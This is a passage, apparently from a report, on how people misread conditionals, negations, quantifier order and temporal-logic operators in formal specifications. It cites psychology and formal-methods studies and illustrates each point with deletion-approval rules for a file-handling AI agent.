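| p → q | 85% |
| ¬p → ¬q | 85% |
| ¬p → q | 81% |

These differences are small, and Vinter and colleagues left polarity out of their regression because it did not improve the predictions enough. The order still fits negative conclusion bias, a tendency to accept an inference more readily when its conclusion is negative. Vinter and colleagues saw signs of this bias in the abstract group. Oaksford, Chater and Larkin describe earlier experiments in which it was most common for denying the antecedent and modus tollens.

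The bias would produce this order because of the conclusions each rule leads to. The rule "if a file is not approved, it is locked" has the form ¬p → q. Both fallacies lead to negative conclusions, that an approved file is not locked and that a locked file is not approved. The valid modus tollens leads to an affirmative one, that an unlocked file is approved. A reader who favors negative conclusions is therefore more likely to accept the fallacies and less likely to accept the valid inference. With "if the agent deletes, the file is not protected", the fallacies lead to affirmative conclusions and modus tollens to a negative one, so the same bias steers the reader toward the valid inference.

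These scores are much higher than those on the selection task, and higher than the accuracy of people judging whole specifications in the capture-the-flag game. But reviewing a specification may require many inferences. If a reviewer has an 85% chance of getting each one right and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of ten right is only about 20%. The participants also only had to say what followed from a rule, not whether it was the right rule.

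### Conditionals inside conditionals

Later results with Z support the same conclusion. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students near the end of a specification course. The students understood a single conditional 83% of the time. Rewriting p → q as the equivalent ¬p ∨ q made almost no difference (82.5%), so the arrow itself does not seem to have caused the errors. When one conditional contained another, the share of correct answers fell to 66%. Siu and colleagues point out that everyone in this sample was learning formal methods at the time, so other readers may do worse.

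The company might need a nested conditional if shared files require their owner's approval:

delete → (shared → owner approved).

This means that if the agent deletes a file and the file is shared, the owner has approved. Moving the brackets gives

(delete → shared) → owner approved,

which is a very different rule. Whenever the agent is not deleting the file, the conditional in brackets is vacuously true, so the rule demands the owner's approval. The agent would violate it by leaving a file alone that its owner had never approved for deletion. To notice this, a reviewer has to apply vacuous truth to one part of the formula and then modus ponens to the whole.

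### What people mean by "if"

Calling all these answers errors assumes that "if" means the material conditional. Many psychologists and philosophers reject that assumption, arguing that people use "if" in other, sensible ways and reason well by their own standards.

People sometimes read "if" as "if and only if". A parent who promises a child ice cream if she tidies her room normally also means that she will get none if she doesn't. Blochowiak, Castelain and Rodriguez-Villagra (2022) outline a standard view, due to the philosopher Paul Grice, that logical words have exact meanings but people often interpret them differently in conversation. On the "if and only if" reading, denying the antecedent and affirming the consequent are both valid.

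People who work with software requirements disagree about whether "if A, then B" also means that B does not happen without A. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed 104 practitioners, almost all in Germany, 12 conditional sentences from requirements documents or based on them, and asked what happens if the first event does not occur. In 51% of answers, practitioners said that the sentence left this open, as the material conditional does. In 46.9%, they said that the second event would not occur either, which is the "if and only if" reading. Familiarity with the subject did not settle the disagreement. For sentences about an automatic car door, practitioners treated the first event as necessary for the second in 54.3% of answers. For sentences about aerospace systems, which most participants presumably knew less about,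 they did not do so in a small majority of answers.

Fischbach and colleagues also asked participants whether the second event happens at the same time as the first, immediately after it or at some later point, or whether the order doesn't matter. Only 13% of answers were that the order doesn't matter. None of the options put the then-part *before* the if-part, which is the order the deletion rule requires.

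Another reading, whose best-known advocates include the psychologists Jonathan Evans and David Over, treats "if" as a statement of probability. On this view, as Geiger explains in a dissertation on conditionals, people judge "if p then q" by supposing that p is true and asking how probable q then is. Suppose the agent deletes two out of 100 files, one of them without approval. Read as a material conditional, "if the agent deletes, the file was approved" is true of 99 of the 100 files, but the probability that a deleted file had approval is only 50%. Most people would consider the 50% a better measure of how far to trust the rule.

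Oaksford and Chater use probability to defend the participants who fail the selection task. They treat the task as choosing which evidence to collect. The participant is deciding whether q always accompanies p or the two are unrelated, and wants the card that will reduce that uncertainty most on average.

For the file company, assume that the agent deletes 10% of files, that 10% of the files it keeps have approval, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Oaksford and Chater's method then gives the following values, in bits, where one bit would settle the question.

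| Log | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 1: deleted | 0.76 |
| 3: approved | 0.16 |
| 4: not approved | 0.05 |
| 2: kept | 0 |

Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent very likely kept any file that lacks approval, so opening log 4 seldom helps. Log 3 is more useful because an approved file is much more likely to have been deleted if deletion and approval go together. Logs 1 and 3, the popular choice, are therefore the best pair on these assumptions. This result depends on deletions and approvals both being rare, and Oaksford and Chater argue that the things people describe with everyday conditionals usually are rare.

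This is a good defense of someone investigating whether deletion and approval tend to go together. The company, however, needs to find any unapproved deletion of the payroll records, because even one would cause the harm that the rule should prevent. Of logs 3 and 4, only log 4 could contain such a deletion.

### When a sensible reading leads to a wrong verdict

Godden and Zenker (2015) reject the claim that the two fallacies are ordinarily good reasoning. They argue that on any prevailing interpretation of "if", the conclusions depend on facts that the conditional does not state, and the arguments fail unless the speaker supplies them. Someone who concludes from an approval that the agent will delete the file may well be right, but only because they know something else about the agent.

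The software applies the material conditional, so a reviewer who reads a rule differently can misjudge the specification, even if their reading is sensible. For example, a reviewer might read delete → approved as "if and only if". Whether that leads to a wrong verdict depends on what the company wants.

| What the company wants | Correct verdict | The reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions without approval, and no duty to delete | Accept | Reject |
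| Deletion of all approved files and no others | Reject | Accept |
| No deletions at all | Reject | Reject |

In the first case, the reviewer wrongly thinks the rule forces the agent to delete every approved file, and the company loses only the time it takes to clear up the misunderstanding. The second case is a false acceptance, because the rule lets the agent ignore approved requests and the reviewer believes it doesn't. In the third, the misreading makes no difference, because the rule permits approved deletions on either reading. A misreading matters only if the two readings differ in some situation and the difference changes whether the rule fits what the company wants.

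Reading the rule as a statement of high probability carries a similar risk. If 999 of 1,000 deletions had approval, most people would call "if the agent deletes, the file was approved" true for practical purposes. The formula G(delete → approved) is false for that history because it requires approval for every deletion. A reviewer who reads it as a strong tendency may approve it without realizing that it blocks the one deletion in a thousand for which the company would have skipped approval.

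The defense of ordinary "if" applies best to people reading English. The Hertfordshire participants were reading a symbol with a fixed definition, in a language that has a separate symbol for "if and only if". Their results also don't fit a consistent "if and only if" reading. Someone who read the arrow that way would commit both fallacies equally often, but participants erred 27% of the time on one and 15% on the other. Modus tollens is also valid on that reading, yet they got it wrong 17% of the time.

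One possible reason people have trouble with modus tollens is that they read a conditional as a statement of probability. Suppose an agent deletes 900 of 1,000 files, 855 of them with approval, and that 5 of the 100 files it keeps lack approval. The rule "if the agent deleted a file, the file had approval" holds for 95% of the deleted files, so it seems fairly trustworthy. But the agent deleted 45 of the 50 files without approval, so inferring from a missing approval that it kept the file would be wrong nine times out of ten. In a Z specification, however, the rule has no exceptions, so the inference is always safe.

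## Negation and quantifier order

Modus tollens and denying the antecedent both start from a negated fact, such as "the file has no approval". Specifications also negate combinations of facts, and then the reader has to work out how much of the formula the "not" covers. The scope of a negation, quantifier or temporal operator is the part of the formula it applies to. Two formulas can contain the same words and differ only in scope, so comparing a specification with its English description clause by clause may not reveal a scope error.

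### "Not" in front of a combination

Suppose the company wants an alert about any deletion that lacks a person's approval, a log entry, or both. An engineer might describe the condition as "the deletion is not approved and logged", which can be read in at least three ways.

| approved | logged | ¬(approved ∧ logged) | ¬approved ∧ ¬logged | ¬approved ∧ logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false | false |
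| true | false | **true** | false | false |
| false | true | **true** | false | **true** |
| false | false | **true** | **true** | false |

The company wants an alert whenever approval, logging, or both are missing, which is ¬(approved ∧ logged). With ¬approved ∧ ¬logged, the monitor sends an alert only when both are missing. If the agent deletes the payroll records without approval but logs the deletion, the monitor sends no alert.

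De Morgan's laws give the correct way to move a "not" inside the brackets:

- ¬(p ∧ q) is equivalent to ¬p ∨ ¬q.
- ¬(p ∨ q) is equivalent to ¬p ∧ ¬q.

Under De Morgan's laws, moving a negation inside a statement changes "and" to "or" and "or" to "and". By the same laws, "never a deletion without approval" and "every deletion is approved" are the same rule. As in the section on conditionals, *approved* is true once a person has approved the deletion.

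1. "Never a deletion without approval" is G ¬(delete ∧ ¬approved).
2. By De Morgan, this is G(¬delete ∨ ¬¬approved).
3. The two negations of *approved* cancel, which leaves G(¬delete ∨ approved).
4. That is G(delete → approved), because both are false only when *delete* is true and *approved* is false.

"No approval, no deletion", or G(¬approved → ¬delete), is also equivalent. Software treats all these formulas alike, but people may find some harder than others.

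### What people do with negative sentences

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people find negative sentences harder to verify than affirmative ones. *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions* (Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird, 2014) summarizes the early experiments, which used sentences such as "The circle is not above the triangle". Wason and Jones also found in 1963 that true affirmatives were easier to verify than false affirmatives, but true negatives were harder than false negatives.

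Clark and Chase (1972) and others developed theories of the mental steps involved in checking a negated sentence against a picture. One simple explanation is that people first check the sentence without its "not" and then reverse the answer. Take the sentence "The circle is not above the triangle." If the circle is above the triangle, the sentence without "not" fits the picture, and the reader only has to reverse a "yes". If the circle is below, the reader has to handle a mismatch and then reverse the answer.

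Many safety rules are prohibitions, such as "the agent does not delete the payroll records." When the agent behaves well, a reviewer checking its trace against such a rule has to verify a true negative sentence, which is harder than verifying a false one. A reviewer with plenty of time can probably handle one such sentence. Negated combinations are a more serious problem because people get them wrong even without time pressure.

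Khemlani and colleagues gave 22 adults statements in which a man called Bob affirmed or denied something about his clothes. For example, Bob denied that he wore a yellow shirt and he wore blue pants. Participants saw the four combinations of shirt and pants and marked every one that was possible given what Bob had said. Each participant did this for "and", "or" and "if", once affirmed and once denied. The table shows how many participants marked exactly the combinations that logic allows, taking "or" to include the case where both parts are true.

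| Statement | Bob affirmed it | Bob denied it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86% | 18% |
| If A then B | 45% | 14% |
| A or B | 9% | 86% |

The 9% for "or" understates how well participants did, since another 59% took "A or B" to mean one or the other but not both, which is a normal way to use the word. Under that reading, someone who denies "A or B" might have worn both, but hardly anyone marked that combination. Participants seem to have switched readings depending on whether Bob was affirming or denying.

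When Bob denied "A and B", 45% of participants marked only the case where he wore neither. They took ¬(A ∧ B) to mean ¬A ∧ ¬B, the mistake that would leave the company without its alerts.

In a second experiment, 21 other adults had to write denials themselves. Given "Mary likes espresso and she enjoys biscotti", they had to answer with a full sentence beginning with "No". They denied "or" statements correctly 67% of the time and conditionals 28% of the time. Nobody correctly denied an "and" statement, which in this example would mean saying that Mary doesn't like espresso or doesn't enjoy biscotti. In 66% of the answers, participants denied both halves.

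Khemlani and colleagues argue that "No, Mary doesn't like espresso" would be a good denial from a speaker who knew this about Mary, but the participants knew nothing about her. Counting such answers as correct raises the score for "and" only to 14%.

Their explanation is that people understand a statement by imagining the possibilities it allows, and prefer to imagine as few as possible. "A and B" allows one possibility and its denial allows three. "A or B" allows three and its denial allows only one, so it is easier to deny. A rival theory, in which people apply rules of logic to the form of a sentence, predicts that denying "or" should be harder than denying "and" because it takes more steps. The results contradict that prediction. Macbeth, Crivello and colleagues, in *Chronometrical Evidence Supports the Model Theory of Negation*, tested the theory that people imagine possibilities by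 timing them on negated "and" and "or" statements, and the results also supported it.

The participants were small groups of people recruited online, and the task was unfamiliar to them. In preliminary studies, they did so badly when asked about the "negation" of a statement that the researchers switched to the word "denial". Engineers know what negation means, but if the engineer who writes the alert and the colleague who reviews it both deny "approved and logged" as most of these participants did, the engineer will write ¬approved ∧ ¬logged and the reviewer will miss the error.

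### The opposite of a conditional

A reviewer often needs to negate a rule to find out what would break it. The negation of "if the agent deletes, the file was approved" is delete ∧ ¬approved, which describes a deletion without approval. Many people instead arrive at delete → ¬approved because they apply the "not" only to the then-part. In Khemlani and colleagues' first experiment, 59% of participants read a denied conditional this way, and 14% read it correctly. In the second, 34% of the denials participants wrote had this form, and another 21% consisted only of the negated then-part.

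Khemlani and colleagues say that conditionals are harder to deny than "or" but easier than "and". In the first experiment, this holds only if the narrow reading counts as acceptable. By the strict standard, three people got the denied conditional right and four got the denied "and" right, which is no real difference. The second experiment is better evidence for the ranking.

Some psychologists defend "if A then not B" as the correct denial of "if A then B". Khemlani and colleagues object that a denial should be true exactly when the original is false, whereas these two statements can both be false. For example, if some Democrats are honest and others aren't, then "if they are Democrats then they are honest" and "if they are Democrats then they are not honest" are both false.

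The same problem would undermine a search of the company's records for every trace that breaks the rule G(delete → approved). A single unapproved deletion breaks the rule, so the correct search is for F(delete ∧ ¬approved). A reviewer who takes the narrow reading might instead search for G(delete → ¬approved), which finds traces in which *every* deletion lacks approval. That search would miss a trace in which an agent deletes an old draft with approval and then the payroll records without it. It would also find traces without any deletions, since the conditional is vacuously true in all of their states.

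### Whether formal notation protects trained readers

The Bob experiment used English, which doesn't mark where a negation's scope ends. Formal notation marks it with brackets, and its readers have usually studied De Morgan's laws. *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) tested whether this helps trained readers of Z with "and" and "or" statements. The participants still made mistakes, but the notation helped them reason logically, and few of the habits that cause errors in English carried over. This result is among the more encouraging ones for formal review and is a reason not to apply the 0% from the espresso task to engineers reading a formula.

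Negation may still have some effect on trained readers. Vinter (1998) concluded from all the experiments in *Evaluating formal specifications* that whether a term is affirmative or negative influences how people reason about Z, although the effect was small in the study of conditionals.

Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, suggested from preliminary experiments that specification writers could reduce errors by choosing among equivalent forms. Vinter and colleagues later illustrated this with a missile specification containing the rule "if the missile's position differs from the target, the report is a miss." To infer from a reported hit that the missile is at the target, the reader has to use modus tollens. The equivalent rule "if the report is a hit, the position is the target" needs only modus ponens. Their statistical model predicts that the rewriting would cut an expert's chance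 of missing the conclusion from 4.4% to 0.5%, and implies a drop from about 21% to 2.9% for a novice.

These figures are predictions from research on conditionals, and Vinter and colleagues did not test the rewriting itself. The best form also depends on what the reader wants to know. "If the agent deletes, the file was approved" suits an auditor who starts from a deletion, while someone who starts from an unapproved file is better served by "If the file was not approved, the agent does not delete it," despite its two negations.

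### Which quantifier comes first

Scope also explains why the order of quantifiers matters. "Every deletion has some approver" and "some approver approves every deletion" are formally

∀d ∃p approves(p, d) and ∃p ∀d approves(p, d),

where d stands for a deletion and p for a person. In ∀d ∃p, the choice of person falls within the scope of "every deletion", so it can differ from one deletion to the next. In ∃p ∀d, the person comes first and has to be the same throughout.

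Suppose the agent deletes three files and three people can approve deletions.

| Deletion | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old draft | approves | – | – |
| Duplicate invoice | – | approves | – |
| Expired contract | – | – | approves |

Every deletion has an approver because every row contains an approval, but nobody approves every deletion because no column is full. If Ana had approved all three deletions, it would be true both that every deletion has an approver and that someone approves every deletion. A full column puts an approval in every row, so ∃p ∀d implies ∀d ∃p, but the reverse doesn't hold. Of the 512 ways to fill in a table of this size, 343 give every deletion an approver, and only 169 of those include a person who approves all three.

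The company may reasonably want either rule. If it only wants a human to decide about each file, ∃p ∀d is too strict, because it blocks the agent whenever Ana is on vacation and Ben takes over. ∀d ∃p is too permissive if the company wants one accountable person to see the whole list, perhaps because several harmless-looking deletions could together destroy a project.

English doesn't reliably distinguish the two quantifier orders. "Every deletion is approved by a manager" can mean that one manager approves all deletions or that different managers can approve different ones, and people use the situation to decide which is meant. Someone who hears that "a guard is on duty every night" will assume that the guards take turns.

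### How people handle several quantifiers

Mathematics teachers have studied this problem because definitions in calculus depend on quantifier order. Dubinsky and Yiparaki (2000) found that novice students are likely to read "there exists … for every" statements as "for every … there exists" statements. According to teaching material from Virginia Tech, a student may overlook the order entirely, or may notice it and visibly struggle to work out what it changes.

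A reviewer with the students' habit would read ∃p ∀d as the weaker rule ∀d ∃p. In the deletion rule, this mistake is fairly safe. The reviewer may approve a formula that is stricter than intended, and the company will notice when the agent refuses to delete files that have approval. The mistake is more dangerous when the quantifiers are in the if-part of a safeguard. Suppose the agent must leave a folder alone if every file in it is still in use by somebody, and the engineer writes

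(∃p ∀f uses(p, f)) → ¬delete folder,

where f stands for a file in the folder. A reviewer who reads this as "for every file there is someone who uses it" will approve it. But the formula protects the folder only if one person uses all the files. If Ana uses half of them and Ben the rest, the agent may delete the folder.

Negating such statements adds to the difficulty. In earlier work, Dubinsky and colleagues found that students had trouble negating sentences with several quantifiers. Those who tried to negate the meaning of the whole sentence at once did worse than those who applied symbolic rules or negated one piece at a time. Under the symbolic rules, moving a "not" past "for all" turns it into "there exists", and vice versa. So ¬∀d ∃p approves(p, d) becomes ∃d ¬∃p approves(p, d) and then ∃d ∀p ¬approves(p, d), which means that some deletion has no approver. Someone who mistook the negation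 for "no deletion has an approver" would design an alarm that goes off only when every deletion lacks an approver.

*Reasoning by rule or model?* (Johnson-Laird, 1988) describes an experiment by Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Tabossi in which 11 adults read pairs of statements with several quantifiers and drew conclusions in their own words. One pair was "None of the artists is related to any of the beekeepers" and "All of the beekeepers are related to all of the chemists". It follows that none of the artists is related to any of the chemists. In another pair, the second statement had "some of the chemists" instead of "all of the chemists". Then it follows only that some of the chemists are not related to any of the artists.

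The first pair allows essentially one arrangement of the families, but the second allows several, and a conclusion has to hold in all of them. Participants correctly answered 77% of the problems with one arrangement, but only 23% of those with several. The word "some" was not itself the obstacle, since they got 67% right on a problem that contained it but allowed only one arrangement.

These problems closely resemble questions about what an agent can affect. Suppose that some of a company's folders sync, so that a deletion in one also happens in the other, and that syncing passes along a chain of folders. The rules are that none of the agent's folders syncs with any shared folder, and that every shared folder syncs with every payroll folder. If there is at least one shared folder, the agent's deletions can't reach payroll. If the second rule ended "with some payroll folder" instead, the rules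 would guarantee only that at least one payroll folder is safe. A reviewer who pictures a single arrangement of folders may think that all the payroll folders are safe.

Eleven people is a very small sample, but Johnson-Laird describes a similar result from a task without quantifiers. Eighteen adults read descriptions of where pieces of tableware stood relative to one another. They answered 70% correctly when the description fitted one layout and 46% when it fitted two layouts with the same answer. When the two layouts gave different answers, so that no conclusion followed, only 8% of responses were correct. These people seem to have answered from a single layout, much as the capture-the-flag participants may have stopped at one winning plan.

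Neither experiment tests whether people confuse ∀∃ with ∃∀. Participants may have read each statement correctly and then failed to think of the other arrangements.

The closest evidence on formal notation comes from *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997), which tested trained readers of Z on syllogisms, arguments such as "All payroll files are confidential; some confidential files are approved for deletion; so some payroll files are approved for deletion". This example is invalid because the approved files may all be non-payroll files. Many of the errors people make with such arguments in everyday language also appeared in Z. Notation therefore seems to protect trained readers from errors less with quantifiers than with "and" and "or". A possible reason is that a reader can list the four true-or-false combinations of two facts, but has no such short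 list for a statement about all files.

Each statement in a syllogism has only one quantifier, so this study doesn't test quantifier order either. After their four studies, Vinter and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet examined nested constructs.

### Temporal operators are quantifiers over moments

G and F raise the same problem, because G means "for all moments" and F means "there exists a moment". Nesting them again gives two possible orders. Let *complete* be true whenever the company has an up-to-date backup of all its files.

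- GF complete: for every moment there is a later or equal moment at which the backup is complete. It is complete again and again, forever.
- FG complete: there is a moment from which the backup is complete at every later moment. It is permanently complete from some point on.

| Backup complete? (forever) | GF complete | FG complete |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, … | Accepts | Rejects |
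| no, no, no, yes, yes, yes, … | Accepts | Accepts |
| yes, yes, yes, no, no, no, … | Rejects | Rejects |

A company that backs up its files every night and edits them every day produces the first trace. The trace satisfies GF complete but not FG complete, which would hold only if people eventually stopped editing. As with approvers, the "there exists … for every" form implies the "for every … there exists" form.

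Neither formula makes deletion safe. GF complete allows any finite gap between backups, and FG complete allows any finite period without a backup at the start. The agent could delete files during either gap. If the company wants a backup to exist whenever the agent deletes something, the rule is G(delete → complete).

On finite traces, GF and FG are equivalent. In the last state, *F complete* and *G complete* both mean that the backup is complete in that state, so *GF complete* and *FG complete* are true of exactly those traces that end with a complete backup. A reviewer who learned the difference on infinite traces may approve *GF complete* for finite ones, expecting it to require repeated backups, when it requires only that the backup be complete at the end.

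The order of the quantifiers over files and moments can also be switched. "Eventually every file has a backup" could mean ∀f F backup(f), where each file has a current backup at some moment, or F ∀f backup(f), where all files have one at the same moment. If the contracts and the payroll files each have current backups at some moment, but never at the same moment, the trace satisfies ∀f F backup(f) but not F ∀f backup(f). In that case, an agent that wipes the server after checking only ∀f F backup(f) will lose data.

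Moving a negation inward swaps G and F, just as it swaps "for all" and "there exists". ¬GF complete is therefore equivalent to FG ¬complete, which means that from some point on, the backup is never complete. A careless reader might take the formula to mean only that the backup is sometimes incomplete.

The equivalences between these formulas can be proved, but how people read them is an empirical question. The experiments described so far in this section tested denials in English, relations between people or objects, and logic in Z, but none used temporal operators. That people who confuse ∃∀ with ∀∃ will also confuse FG with GF has only been inferred. The shared structure makes this plausible, but moments come in a fixed order, so a reader can sketch a timeline. This might make GF and FG easier to tell apart than two rules about approvers.

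### Quantifying over whole traces

An LTL formula also leaves one quantifier unstated. An agent satisfies an LTL specification if *every* trace it can produce satisfies the formula. "The agent does not satisfy G(delete → approved)" therefore means that at least one of its traces contains an unapproved deletion, whereas "the agent satisfies ¬G(delete → approved)" means that all of them do. An agent that usually asks for approval but sometimes doesn't will fail checks of both the rule and its negation. A reviewer who sees only that the check of the negation failed can't conclude that the agent follows the rule.

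Some requirements need a quantifier over traces in the formula itself. Suppose the company wants it always to be possible to get a deleted file back. Computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can refer to alternative futures, expresses this as

AG EF present,

where *present* is true when the file is in its place, A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". From every state the agent can reach, there must be at least one continuation in which the file is present at some point. Replacing E with A gives AG AF present, which demands that the file actually come back on every path.

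No LTL formula about when the file is present can express AG EF present. Suppose one agent moves a deleted file to a recycling bin, from which a person may or may not restore it, and a second agent erases the file for good. Anything that can happen to the file under the second agent can also happen under the first, because a file may stay in the bin forever. Any LTL formula that is true of all the first agent's traces is therefore true of all the second agent's traces too. But AG EF present is true only of the first agent, because a file erased by the second can never be restored.

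This also limits what reviewers can learn from examples. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, one losing path was enough to prove a specification invalid. A trace in which the payroll records disappear and never return doesn't prove that AG EF present is false, because someone might have been able to restore them and chosen not to. The reviewer has to find out what else could have happened at each step, which the trace doesn't show.

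## Always, eventually, next and until

The engineer's second attempt at the deletion rule, (¬delete) U approve, translates into English as "no deletion until there is an approval". Three traces show where this rule goes wrong, although it sounds right. In all three, nothing happens after s₂. In the second, the approval is for the draft only.

| s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | Wanted? | (¬delete) U approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
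| – | – | – | Yes | Rejects |
| approve | delete the draft | delete the payroll records | No | Accepts |
| delete | approve | – | No | Rejects |

The first trace fails because U requires that an approval eventually occur. The second passes because U restricts only the states before the approval. The formula therefore allows both deletions, even though nobody approved deleting the payroll records.

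Weak until, written W, drops the demand that the second part ever come true:

p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p.

The engineer's third version of the rule is therefore (¬delete) W approve, which still lets one approval cover any number of deletions. To require a new approval after each deletion, the engineer could write

((¬delete) W approve) ∧ G(delete → X((¬delete) W approve)).

The second half means that after each deletion, there must be another approval before the next deletion. The payroll trace violates this formula. So does an agent that collects two approvals and then makes both deletions, although the company might be happy with that behavior.

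Confusing U with W can cause harm, depending on how the software uses the formula. For a monitor that blocks forbidden calls in an open-ended session, U and W are equivalent. While the agent has deleted nothing, an approval could still come, so the monitor can never report that (¬delete) U approve has failed for lack of one. But planning software constructs behavior that satisfies the formula, so with U it has to make sure that an approval comes. As a result, an agent with nothing to delete might keep asking people for approval.

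### Slips and misconceptions

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such errors after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew LTL.

They distinguish mistakes, which can have any cause, from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about the subject. Someone may give a wrong answer because they were tired or ticked the wrong box. But a child who thinks × means "add" will say that 4 × 3 is 7, and will make the same error next time.

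A reviewer will probably catch a slip. But if the engineer and the reviewer share a misconception, the engineer writes a formula that doesn't mean what the engineer intended, and the reviewer misreads it as having the intended meaning.

Greenman and colleagues looked for misconceptions about LTL in four rounds. In 2020, 90 students in a logic course answered questions about LTL and wrote new ones for each other, and the team identified 15 suspected misconceptions from the results. In 2021, 57 students in the same course took a test based on the most revealing questions. They judged whether traces satisfied formulas, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English descriptions. Then 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, answered nine questions each from the same pool. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate misconceptions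 from slips.

In a second study, published in 2024, Greenman and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers from students at two universities and attendees of a symposium on temporal logic in AI. They also covered finite traces and added six kinds of error to the catalog.

### The catalog of misconceptions

The catalog now has 14 kinds of error. The table shows eight of them, using formulas for the file company. As before, *approved* is true once a person has approved the deletion.

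| Misconception | Formula | Wrong reading | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak until | (¬delete) U approve | No deletion before an approval, which may never come | No deletion before an approval, which has to come |
| Exclusive until | (¬delete) U approve | The agent deletes as soon as the approval comes | The agent may delete from then on, but need not |
| Implicit always | delete → approved | Every deletion has approval | A deletion in the first state has approval |
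| Implicit eventually | G(delete → notify) | The agent reports each deletion sooner or later | The agent reports each deletion in the same state |
| Wrong state index | F(delete ∧ log) | At some point the agent deletes, then writes a log entry | At some point the agent does both in one state |
| Spreading next | G(request → X X X ¬delete) | After a request, the agent deletes nothing for three states | The agent deletes nothing in the third state after a request |
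| Implicit prefix | F(delete ∧ X G ¬delete) | The agent deletes exactly once | The agent deletes at least once and eventually stops |
| Length (finite traces) | G(check → X X check) | After its first check, the agent checks every second state until the session ends | The agent never checks |

About half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the 29 researchers mistook U for weak until. Others read U too strongly and assumed that its first part has to become false when its second part becomes true. The English word "until" can suggest this, depending on the context. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the first robot might well stay at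 the dock after its battery is full.

One of the test formulas, (red U blue) ∧ G red, describes a panel of colored lights and reveals both errors. It means that red is always on and that blue comes on at some point. Someone who reads U as weak until will think that blue may stay off. The formula contradicts itself on the exclusive reading, because red would have to go off when blue comes on. A reviewer with that reading would also think that (¬delete) U approve requires the agent to carry out an approved deletion, which is similar to misreading delete → approved as approved → delete.

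Implicit always is probably the most dangerous misconception for the deletion rule. Without G in front, delete → approved applies only to the initial state, s₀. If the agent starts its session by listing a folder, the formula is vacuously true, whatever the agent deletes afterwards.

*Right or Wrong* (Jovanovic and Sullivan, 2024) describes an exercise from a teaching website for Alloy, a modeling language, in which students had to formalize the rule that a protected file never goes to the trash. One student wrote that no protected file is in the trash but left out "always", so the formula restricted only the first state. The website responds to a wrong formula with a counterexample, and the student added "always" on the next try.

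Students submitted 6,269 formulas with temporal operators to the site, and 24% of these were correct. Another 57% were well formed but wrong, and four in five of those allowed behavior that the exercise prohibited. Because students often tried the same exercise several times, these figures don't show how many students ended up with a wrong formula. They also leave out attempts like the one about the trash, which used no temporal operator, because Jovanovic and Sullivan classified submissions by the operators they contained.

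A missing G was also the most common error in the formulas people wrote for Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor in which a missing G accounted for 29% of the wrong answers.

People make the same error when they read formulas. The formula red → X X X red applies only if red is on in the first state, but four researchers and four of the 11 students who thought aloud read it as a rule for every state. Each researcher was shown three randomly chosen questions out of the five on reading formulas, so only about 17 of them would have seen this one.

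Other misconceptions are about when a requirement must hold. If each action by the agent is a separate step, the agent cannot delete a file and report it in the same state, so G(delete → notify) forbids all deletions. A reviewer who reads an "eventually" into the formula will think it allows a later report, and approve the formula. Gordon noticed that "and" can mean "and then" in everyday English, which leads to similar errors. Two students and two researchers in the 2022 study wrote the equivalent of delete ∧ log when they needed delete ∧ X log.

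Spreading next, or reading a run of Xs as covering every state along the way, can make a rule look safer than it is. Suppose the company wants the agent to wait three steps after a deletion request, so that people have time to object. The formula G(request → X X X ¬delete) lets the agent delete the file in the next state, because three Xs refer to a single state three steps ahead. Greenman and colleagues suspected this misconception after their first round but dropped it when they found little further evidence. In the 2024 study, it appeared in 23 answers from beginners. The more advanced groups did not show it, but their test left out two of the questions that revealed it.

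Experts did make the implicit prefix error. To express that red is on exactly once, 14 people in the 2024 study wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which allows any number of earlier red states. Four of them were in the symposium group. Each person in that group got two of the five writing questions at random, so only about ten of the 24 would have seen this one. A correct formula is

(¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

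In both formulas, the bracketed red state is the last red state. In the correct formula, the "until" also makes it the first. People in these studies made this error when writing formulas, not when describing them, but a reviewer who would have made the same error has no reason to object to it.

Some errors come from the names of the operators. In one version of the test, students wrote X, the "next" operator, as "after". In English, "after" connects two events, and some students used it that way, writing in effect "red after not red". The software accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the last round, and the designers of Alloy agreed to change the language to reject such formulas.

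### When the trace ends

In LTL, a trace goes on forever, but most agent sessions end. In the finite-trace version, F p requires p to come true before the session ends, and G p requires p to hold in every state, including the last. The ordinary "next", X p, requires a next state where p holds, while weak next is also true if the session has no next state.

The same formula can therefore mean different things on finite and infinite traces. The rule that requires a new approval after each deletion contains G(delete → X(…)). On finite traces, it rejects every session that ends with a deletion, because X requires another state. To accept those sessions, the engineer would have to use weak next. A monitor can also distinguish U from W on finite traces, because it can report (¬delete) U approve as violated once a session ends without an approval.

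The meaning of G(check → X X check) changes even more on finite traces. Suppose the formula is meant to make the agent check for objections every second step. On an infinite trace, a first check leads to an endless series of checks. On a finite trace, each check still requires another two states later, but the trace eventually ends, so only a trace in which the agent never checks satisfies the formula. Seven answers in the 2024 study, including one from the symposium group, did not account for this problem in a similar formula about lights.

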